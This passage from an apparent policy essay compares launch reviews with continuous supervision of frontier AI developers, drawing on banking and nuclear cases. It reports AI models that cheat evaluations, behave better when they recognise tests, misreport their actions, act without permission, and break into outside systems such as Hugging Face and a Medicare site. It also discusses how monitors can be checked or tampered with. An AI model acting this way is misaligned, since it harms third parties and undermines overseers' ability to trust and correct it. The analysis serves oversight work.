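Testers also have less time than they used to. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Apollo had three days with Astra, and it had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought for only two of them. Testers often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can make, so they can't run large tests before launch. They can't easily demand more access, because companies give it voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher.

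The number of tests matters most for rare failures. If testers run a model 10,000 times and it never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 similar tasks. A popular model that gets a million such tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 300 times a day. With 100,000 clean runs, the limit would fall to about 30 a day, which might still be too many if one failure could cause a catastrophe.

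More time would also let testers check what their results mean. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need for it. The model cheated so much that the estimates ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, and The Decoder reports that METR considered none of them reliable. Designing a test that is harder to cheat on takes time and can be expensive. The head of one testing company told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require secret software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

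A law could give reviewers several months, enough computing power and the same access as the developer's own testers. That would make the review slower and more expensive. But the tests of 2026 are brief mostly because of voluntary arrangements and commercial pressure, so they are weak evidence about what a well-funded regulator could do.

Longer testing would bring some danger. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents that went beyond their instructions during AISI's safety tests. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards to test their full abilities, but it had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests in real time. A regulator would need to guard a model during the review about as carefully as the developer does.

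### After clearance

Reviewers test one version of a model, but developers keep changing the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a test result stays valid until the next update, when testers can evaluate the model again. This approach works as long as training and use are separate. If a model learned continuously from its users, testers would have no fixed version to evaluate.

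A product can change quickly even without continuous learning. OpenAI published its safety document for Astra on 3 September 2026. By 29 September, it had updated some of the alignment tests, corrected results from a wrongly configured health test, and added sections on two further models and on dots, a new product consisting of always-on agents that use Astra. A reviewer who cleared Astra at the start of the month might not have tested it as an agent that runs all day, even though OpenAI built dots from existing abilities. The August change to Fable 5's biology filters posed the same problem.

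People also learn to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. Scores in *EvalDetectBench* depended on how the researchers phrased their questions, and a phrasing that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Similarly, reviewers who test for dangerous abilities with clumsy prompts may clear a model that becomes much more capable once somebody finds better prompts or builds better tools for it.

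Sometimes people learn something new about the risk while the model and its tools stay the same. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain after disclosures of how models had behaved during hacking tests.

### When a late check works

Despite these gaps, a late check stopped a release in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than the previous one in two kinds of alignment test. It wasn't always honest about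 what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services that might be unsafe.

METR had been listing much the same faults in its catalogue of incidents, so at least some of the behaviour that causes trouble inside companies also shows up in tests before launch. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of what its testers found. Anthropic had likewise held Mythos Preview back from general release in April.

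OpenAI ran the GPT-6.1 tests itself, with better access than outsiders usually get, and no law required it to act on the results. A company facing closer competition might have launched the model anyway. These are reasons to make such checks compulsory and give reviewers good access. But the check worked because the model's faults were visible, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have caught a model that behaved well only during tests. Cancelling a public launch also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, though Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that internal development should be safe too.

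A launch review can also draw on evidence from long before the launch. The regulator could refuse to consider a model unless its developer had tested it at several stages of training and recorded every serious incident. In June, METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company monitored internal use and was willing to share what it found.

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on 54,218 tasks that its employees had previously given to AI agents. Each model carried out the next step of each task, with a simulation replacing the real computer systems. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Because the tasks were real, Astra mentioned being tested in only 9.6% of them. Among the tasks in which neither model mentioned it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI graded the results itself with an AI monitor, and the models may have recognised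 some tests without saying so, but this evidence is more convincing than a good score in an obviously artificial test.

Since those tasks came from the past use of other models, a developer can run this kind of test before its staff start using the new one. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI began requiring alignment tests at that point, which can block internal use, followed by a period in which only some staff have access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. These measures act as gates, but OpenAI itself decides whether to proceed.

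Outside evaluators have asked for something similar. After the Hugging Face incident, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. Apollo wants tests before, during and after training, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before internal use. According to Axios, some evaluators think outside testing should happen during training instead of right before release.

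Testing during training shouldn't replace the review before launch, since a half-trained model may lack abilities or bad tendencies that the finished one has. Chan also doubts that earlier tests and tighter test environments will be enough, because it is hard for people to build a secure environment for a model much smarter than they are.

### Late gates and gates in general

Some of these objections disappear if the law puts gates earlier or gives reviewers more time, while others don't.

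| What a launch review can miss | A longer launch review | Earlier gates, before training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves during training or internal use | Too late | Can prevent it, if tests reveal the tendency |
| An employee misuses the model before launch | Too late | Can require limits on access, but someone has to keep them in force |
| A thief takes the weights before launch | Too late | Can require good security, but someone has to maintain it |
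| The model recognises tests and behaves better | Helps if reviewers get deeper access | Helps if reviewers get deeper access |
| Failures are rare | Helps, because reviewers can run more tests | Helps somewhat, because reviewers test more often |
| The model or its tools change after clearance | Doesn't help | Doesn't help, unless the change needs a new clearance |

Misbehaviour during internal use is mainly a reason to review AI systems earlier, and a shortage of tests is a reason to review them for longer. Lawmakers could address much of both problems with these changes while still requiring systems to pass a review before launch.

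If a model can recognize tests and behave differently during them, decisions based on those tests are less reliable, whether reviewers make them before launch or supervisors make them afterward. Supervisors who only repeated the reviewers' tests every month would be fooled each time. They would do better only if they could also watch the model doing real work or examine its internal workings, and a review before launch could require much of that evidence too.

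Theft, misuse by insiders and later changes are problems for any gate, because a gate is a decision at one moment and these risks continue between decisions. Regulators could add more gates, for example by requiring a new clearance every month and after every significant change, but they would then need staff inside the company for most of the year and would be close to supervising it continuously. The launch review is still worth keeping because it is the last chance to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model that has passed every earlier check.

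## How continuous supervision of a developer would work

Wills wants public officials to watch frontier AI developers much as bank supervisors watch banks, all year and not only when a company launches something new.

### What supervisors could ask and decide

Wills proposes giving officials both broad access to information and discretion, and each is of little use without the other. An official who may demand any document still has to choose which ones to demand, and a company has little reason to be frank with an official who can't act on its answers. Discretion also lets officials respond in proportion to a problem, so they might give informal advice about a small weakness but delay a launch over a serious one. Wills expects that at first they could help spread good safety practices among developers.

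Wills's longer article behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. Someone who thinks a release gate would be enough should therefore reject supervision by Wills's own criteria. The main reasons to think a gate isn't enough are theft, misuse by insiders and changes after clearance.

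Supporters of the idea have since borrowed two more features from banking and nuclear power. Supervisors should receive information continuously, and the same officials should follow one company long enough to get to know its systems, people and habits. They don't necessarily need to work on site. American nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants because there is machinery to inspect, whereas British bank supervisors mostly work away from the banks. AI supervisors could probably do most of their work remotely too, but they should examine a model's weights only on the developer's premises.

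One reason for this caution is that hackers may target the supervisors, as Wills warns. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A national supervisor would hold far more secrets than METR does.

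### From a routine report to an order

Supervisors of large American banks spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the banks send them about their business and risk controls. A frontier developer might similarly report every week how much computing power each training run has used, which unreleased models its staff are using and how many alerts its monitoring systems have raised.

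Computers can check some data as it arrives. FINRA, a private body that polices American securities firms, uses algorithms to search reports of every trade for signs of market manipulation. This works because the reports are in a standard format. An AI supervisor could receive a similar feed of data on computing use or monitoring alerts, but an algorithm wouldn't detect that a company's safety team kept losing arguments about deadlines.

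Bank supervisors talk regularly to people at every level, from board members to specialists, and ask how they became satisfied with particular decisions. They also make spot checks and ask questions without warning, because a company that can predict every question can prepare the answers and neglect everything else.

From time to time, or when something looks wrong, supervisors examine one subject in depth. At an AI developer, they might repeat a safety test whose result surprised them. If they find a fault, they tell the company what it has to correct and by when. The company has good reason to comply, because refusing would bring more examinations, which take up a lot of staff time, and eventually formal enforcement. Supervisors also have a reason to be moderate, because they will want the same staff's help in later work.

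The whole sequence can be slow. Suppose a weekly report arrives on average three and a half days after the event, supervisors take two days to ask about it and ten to examine it, and the company has five days to reply. The supervisors would then issue an order nearly three weeks after the first sign of trouble. That is soon enough to change a four-month training run, but a thief may need only a few hours to copy the model's weights. The law would therefore have to let supervisors order a temporary halt after a strong warning, before they examine it.

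### One training run

Suppose a developer starts a four-month training run in January, lets its staff use the model in May and plans to release it in July. The table shows what supervisors might see at each stage and what should make them investigate further.

| Stage | What supervisors would see | What should prompt a deeper look |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do, its safety plan, and security records for the machines that will hold the weights | A forecast close to a danger threshold without safeguards to match, or a known security fault that nobody has fixed |
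| Checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) | Capability tests and samples of the model's reasoning traces, or chains of thought | A score well above the forecast, traces of the model planning to cheat its graders, or a test that the developer has dropped without explanation |
| First internal use | Monitoring logs, access records for the weights, and a list of who may use the model and for what | An agent that interferes with its monitor, an unexplained copy of the weights, or a sudden fall in alerts |
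| Before release | The final tests, outsiders' attempts to get past the filters, and the evidence from every earlier stage | Good test results from a model that has misbehaved in internal use |

Suppose the developer predicts that the model will score 40 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge at the March checkpoint, and the model scores 55. A supervisor sees both numbers in the weekly report and calls the team that ran the test. The team thinks new training data explain the difference. That may be right, but the March forecast was still 15 points too low, so the forecast for the finished model is probably too low as well.

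The supervisors ask for a version of the checkpoint that doesn't refuse requests, and their specialists find that it gives useful laboratory advice. The supervisors then tell the developer either to filter the remaining training data or to have its strictest protections ready before any staff use the model. The developer chooses the second option. In May the supervisors check whether the protections are in place, and forbid internal use until they are. A review in July would have come two months after staff started using the model.

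In practice, supervisors would have to rely on the developer's automatic monitor, because they couldn't read enough of the logs themselves. If the developer's agents do a million tasks a week and seriously misbehave in 100 of them, an official who reads 1,000 logs at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad case. A fall in the monitor's alerts can be as worrying as a rise, because it may mean that somebody has changed the monitor.

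Supervisors could test the monitor by secretly planting examples of bad behaviour among the real logs. If they plant 50 and the monitor flags 45, it probably catches between 78% and 97% of cases like those. They would learn little from this about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, which is a reason to also read some logs at random.

Supervisors should generally be able to see whatever the developer's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. This might sometimes include the training data, for example if supervisors suspect that an outsider has planted harmful material in it. They would seldom need the details of the training algorithms, which are among the things competitors most want.

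### Judging the company's methods before the risk

Bank supervisors usually look first at how a bank manages risk, and only then at the risk itself. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, checks that a bank has good ways to identify and control its risks, but leaves the bank responsible for them. Examiners have far fewer staff than the bank, so they go into the underlying data only when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's own account is inadequate or misleading.

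This method works best when the supervisor and the company agree on how to measure the risk. Banks use value at risk, an estimate of the loss they should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage. These estimates can be wrong, but a supervisor can at least check whether the company calculated them properly.

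Nobody has a comparable number for the risk of losing control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test might mean only that training taught the model to game the test. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, also finds companies' claims about this risk too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

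A developer's staff could therefore run every test on time, record every result and send the board a clear summary, and still know very little about whether the model is safe if the tests measure the wrong thing. AI supervisors would have to examine the risk itself more often than bank supervisors do. Cotra thinks outside investigators should currently work more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for new evidence, than like auditors, who check claims companies have already made.

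One of METR's own investigations shows the difference. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, including the risk that they will automate AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who only confirmed that Anthropic had a threshold and compared its models with it could have missed that possibility.

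More access didn't remove the uncertainty either. In a companion study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. A law that required a pause when progress doubled would have been very hard to apply to that result.

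The lack of a good measure is a reason to give supervisors discretion, because lawmakers who wrote a fixed rule today might easily choose the wrong number. But it also makes it harder to tell whether supervisors use that discretion well. Wills accepts that companies might not know how to comply and that officials might make arbitrary decisions. Supervisors could reduce both problems by publishing their reasons where they can and by telling each developer in advance which results would worry them.

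### Regulating the developer instead of each model

Supervision applies to a company, whereas many proposed AI laws apply to particular models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should mainly cover large developers. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules could then cover all of a developer's risky activities, including how it trains, secures and uses its models.

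They first argue that it is difficult to decide which models to cover. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1, which did much better than its predecessors by spending longer on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Lawmakers could keep adjusting the threshold, but they would also have to decide which calculations count towards it. For example, a developer may use a lot of computing power on failed training runs or on producing artificial data for the next model.

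A law could apply to developers whose AI systems show dangerous behaviour, but experts still disagree about what to look for. Such a law could also discourage developers from looking, since a company that found dangerous behaviour would then be subject to the law.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with such knowledge. A reviewer might reasonably clear each model separately, although they could be dangerous together.

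The case for continuously supervising a developer is strongest for hosted models and internal use. A hosted model's safety depends on filters and monitoring that the developer runs every day. This makes it more like a financial product, which a bank can turn from safe to risky overnight through a failure in its own procedures. The case is weaker for open-weight releases. Published weights are closer to a pill, which a drug company can't usually make more dangerous after shipping it, so the decision to publish matters much more than how the company behaves afterwards.

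This approach partly solves the problem of distinguishing a new model from an adjusted one, which also arises with release gates. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could regularly report any major new abilities it has found, and report separately when it makes a decision that could substantially increase abilities or risks. Nobody would have to decide whether the result was a new model. A gate could also avoid that question by requiring approval for large increases in risk, though somebody would still have to judge which increases were large.

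A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such tricks in banking and employment law, and that with so few frontier developers it would be obvious who was doing it. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. A company with a budget of $200 million could publish the weights of a dangerous model without coming under a $1 billion rule, so open-weight releases would need their own rule.

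Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument also doesn't require continuous supervision. Covered companies might only have to publish information about their riskiest work, or they might face inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, and they say they might disagree with each other about the details.

### Staff and cost

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most important American banking groups, or 120 to 160 people in all. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI. Supervising each company with a team of the same size would require 75 to 200 people.

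A team of 20 supervisors would cost $10 million a year at $500,000 each, which is generous by government standards. That is 1% of the smallest research budget that the $1 billion rule would cover. Financial regulators usually charge fees to the companies they oversee, and AI developers could easily pay for their own supervision the same way.

Recruiting specialists may be harder than funding the teams. Wills notes that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but thinks the chance to make important decisions would attract some good candidates. The plan also depends on there being few dangerous developers. With 200 of them, teams of 20 would require 4,000 specialists, so supervisors would have to keep full teams for the most dangerous companies and watch the others much less closely.

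### The first evaluators inside a developer

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In an accord with the White House, Anthropic and other developers also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. Its six members have company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

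METR had already begun its study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. A Federal Reserve team would be six to eight times as large and would stay longer than eleven weeks.

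Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove non-public information from what METR publishes, but METR may disclose the removal and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

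Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to involve trade secrets. METR's spring study of four developers, which had a different subject, had fewer problems. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other developers can copy good methods and outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publication also helps people tell careful evaluators from those that are merely friendly to developers. A public supervisor could do its job while publishing much less, because it could act on evidence that the public never sees. METR, however, depends on persuading people, which is harder if it can't show them why it is worried.

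Accenture, a large consulting company, will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. They will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Embedded evaluators should also be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about their use, speak to employees and report incidents. But there are no standards yet for what information these evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings.

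METR and Accenture get their money in very different ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the company's progress, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR raises donations, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

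Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't clearly meet this standard. It uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, more than any other customer. In December 2025, Anthropic also announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture could survive without Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

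METR has closer personal ties to the industry than financial ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. These ties haven't made METR a mere mouthpiece, since it later questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence it couldn't publish. But Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and the November reports don't resolve either complaint.

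| | Public supervisor, as Wills proposes | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The law | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Probably the developers, through compulsory fees | Donors, with free use of models from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who decides what stays secret | The supervisor, within the law | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it removed something | No agreed standard |
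| Power to stop | Can delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence | None | None |

Developers might pay for the work under either system. But a company can't withhold a compulsory fee because it dislikes a finding, and it can't dismiss its supervisors.

Although METR and Accenture are not public supervisors, they can do much of what supervisors do, up to reporting a fault. They can't order Anthropic to correct it, and Anthropic has given neither of them the power to halt training, internal use or a release. If METR's staff saw the surprising biology score in March, they could investigate it, warn Anthropic's managers and publish their conclusion, perhaps without some of the evidence, but Anthropic would still decide whether its employees started using the model in May.

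## Whether supervisors notice and act in time

Even supervisors with full access to a developer can prevent an irreversible harm only if they respond before the point of no return. They have to notice the danger, which includes understanding what they have seen. Then they have to decide what to do, and act until the danger has stopped. The case for relying on supervision therefore depends on this condition:

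*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the point of no return*

Both sides count from when the danger begins. The harm is equally irreversible whether officials miss the deadline by an hour or a year.

### Four dangers and their deadlines

The table applies the condition to four cases, using invented times. Officials handle the planned publication through their ordinary process, and the developer's staff handle the other three.

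| Danger | Time until the point of no return | Notice | Decide | Act | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer plans to publish a dangerous model's weights | 60 days | 6 days | 15 days | 1 day | 22 days |
| A thief is copying the weights | 4.5 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | 10 minutes | Just over 5 hours |
| A group is getting help with a weapon through hosted access | 45 days | 14 days | 2 days | 1 hour | About 16 days |
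| An agent inside the developer starts breaking into another company's computers | 1 hour | 12 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes | About 13 hours |

Officials stop the publication with more than five weeks to spare, but only because someone tested the model 60 days before the upload. If the worrying result had come ten days before the upload, the 22 days officials needed would have been too long. Because the developer chooses the upload date, the law can require a later one. A release gate delays the upload until officials have decided, however long they take. Supervisors can achieve the same with a temporary halt if they notice the danger within those ten days.

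The thief finishes copying the data about 40 minutes before the staff cut the connection. A strict limit on how fast data can leave would have given the same slow staff plenty of time to stop the copy, and officials can check that limit months in advance. Slow supervision can therefore help against a fast danger if officials find the weakness before anyone exploits it.

In the weapon case, staff close the account with about a month to spare, which helps only if the group still needs the model by then. Officials would rarely deal with a single account, and they would do more good by checking how well the filters work and how quickly staff follow up on alerts.

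Noticing the break-in sooner wouldn't be enough to stop the agent. If staff noticed it after five minutes but then discussed it for an hour, they would still be too late. The developer would need software that holds an agent's riskiest actions until a monitor or a person approves them. Holding actions slows the agents down, so a company in a hurry has a reason to hold as few as possible, and supervisors have a reason to check which ones it holds.

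A fast average response can also hide many failures. Suppose officials respond after 10 days in eight cases out of ten and after 60 days in the other two. Their average is 20 days, well within a 30-day deadline, but they miss the deadline a fifth of the time. The chance that supervisors stop a dangerous model in time, *q* in the cost formula for comparing gates with supervision, would be 0.8.

### What closer supervision does to banks

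Banks offer the best evidence on whether supervision reduces risk at all. Supervisors spend the most time on the largest and riskiest banks, so simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would mislead. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing very similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. There are twelve districts across the United States, and Federal Reserve staff give extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that is among the largest in its district may therefore get more supervision than a similar bank in a district with bigger banks.

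In the 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues found that the share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25% lower at banks that got more attention from supervisors. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of a bank's earnings. The reduction in risk was larger during downturns, and the closely supervised banks didn't grow more slowly or make smaller profits.

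Hirtle and colleagues can't rule out other differences between the banks, such as how much local competition they face. Large banks also fail too rarely to compare failure rates, so the researchers had to use signs of ordinary risk instead. Researchers studying AI developers would have the same problem, since a fall in small incidents wouldn't prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision nearly stopped. In 1983, a regional body that supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and between them they were responsible for almost 500 institutions in five states. Later in the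 decade, the norm was no more than three institutions per supervisor.

The rules stayed the same and the move was unrelated to the institutions' performance, so the main change was the loss of supervisors. According to the 2018 working paper by Kandrac and Schlusche, by the end of 1985 the affected institutions had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than others had. The effect averaged about 3.5 to 5 points over the whole period. The institutions' own capital averaged about 3.5% of assets, so if half of an extra 7% had become worthless, the loss would have wiped out a typical institution's capital.

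Changing oil prices in the region might also have affected lending. But Arkansas institutions took more risks than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, didn't show the same pattern.

Early in 1986, other districts promised 250 staff for a six-week burst of inspections, and risk-taking stopped increasing once they arrived. The visiting staff had not known the institutions before, so supervisors may not need years of familiarity with a company to have some effect. But they came too late to prevent the loans the institutions had already made. The neglected institutions were more likely to fail, and officials took longer to close the insolvent ones, which cost taxpayers more.

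These studies give fairly good evidence that supervisors restrain gradual risk-taking. They don't measure how quickly supervisors respond when a particular company is getting into serious trouble.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 while the Federal Reserve was supervising it. The bank had grown from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Many of its depositors had more money there than the government insured, so they had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's investments. On 8 March the bank announced that it was selling some of these investments and wanted to raise capital. Depositors took out over $40 billion the next day, and the bank's managers expected them to take out another $100 billion on 10 March. California's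 regulator closed the bank that day.

Supervisors had long known about several of the underlying problems. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its own review of the failure, acknowledges that examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

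Supervisors were also slow to address the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. On 2 November 2021 they told the bank about six liquidity weaknesses, and all six were still open when it failed 16 months later. At the end of 2022 the bank had 31 open findings in total.

The Federal Reserve review explains why supervisors took so long to give the bank a low rating for its governance. When the bank passed $100 billion in assets in February 2021, a new team began to take over from the one that supervised smaller banks. By that autumn, the new team was considering the low rating. Officials decided they didn't yet have enough evidence, partly because the old team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They issued the low rating in August 2022 and then began to draft an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. They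 were still passing the draft between agencies when the bank failed, almost seven months after the rating.

Supervisors saw the bank's weaknesses but partly failed to notice the danger, because they underestimated how serious the weaknesses were together. They failed more clearly at deciding what to do. They kept collecting evidence and seeking agreement, an approach the Federal Reserve itself calls "too deliberative", and had hardly begun to act. They had well over a year to make the bank stronger, but only about a day once depositors started to leave.

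The Federal Reserve accepts that stricter requirements might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, but they would probably have made it more resilient. The Federal Reserve's review partly blames a change in policy from above, which pressed staff to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the central bank's inspector general, found that the supervisory approach hadn't kept up with the bank's risks. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general criticises the supervisory staff more and doesn't blame a less assertive culture. Better staff work might have been enough if the inspector general is right. But if the Federal Reserve's review is right, even capable supervisors can become slow when their leaders want them to be, which seems a serious risk for AI too.

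### Davis-Besse

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked permanently at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only an inner lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the water. The lining had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

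The inspectors had seen signs of the problem for years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by the office that investigates government programmes for the US Congress, describes several:

- After a repair in 1999, unexplained leakage was between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, compared with about 0.06 in earlier years.
- Workers had to clean acid deposits off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before 1998 the coolers seldom needed cleaning.
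- Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust.
- In 2000, according to a FirstEnergy official, the company showed an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but said they wouldn't have seemed important at the time.

The inspectors missed the danger because they didn't know what the signs meant. The leakage was well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and they trusted the company to deal with it. They didn't pass everything on to specialists who might have recognised the danger. From 2000, the NRC told inspectors to leave minor issues out of their reports, which made it harder for anyone else to connect signs that seemed harmless separately. If a similar rule led AI developers to report only severe incidents, others might miss a pattern in the minor ones.

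The NRC as a whole knew more than its inspectors did. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. Tests had shown that this kind of leak could eat away about four inches of steel a year, enough to get through the lid in roughly 20 months, but few NRC staff knew about the results. In 1993 the NRC had accepted the industry's view that plants would find such leaks before they did much damage, and it never properly checked some of the assumptions behind that view.

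A problem at a different plant eventually led to the discovery. In spring 2001, inspections at Oconee in South Carolina found serious cracks in tubes that passed through a reactor lid. The industry and the NRC then ranked 69 reactors by how likely they were to have the same problem. The NRC asked the owners of the riskiest ones to inspect them by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait.

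FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but then compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. Errors made the NRC's estimate of the risk too low, but even that estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted.

This was also a failure to decide well, though a less serious one. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from mid-February, and FirstEnergy's preferred shutdown date was only about two weeks before the earliest point in that range. The action itself worked once the NRC had set a date, since the plant shut down before anyone was harmed. But the corrosion went undetected for at least four years even with inspectors on site, which is a poor result, and the lining held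 partly by luck.

### The Medicare breach

AI agents can cause harm much faster than acid corrosion or a bank run. On 19 June 2026, between about four and five in the morning, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

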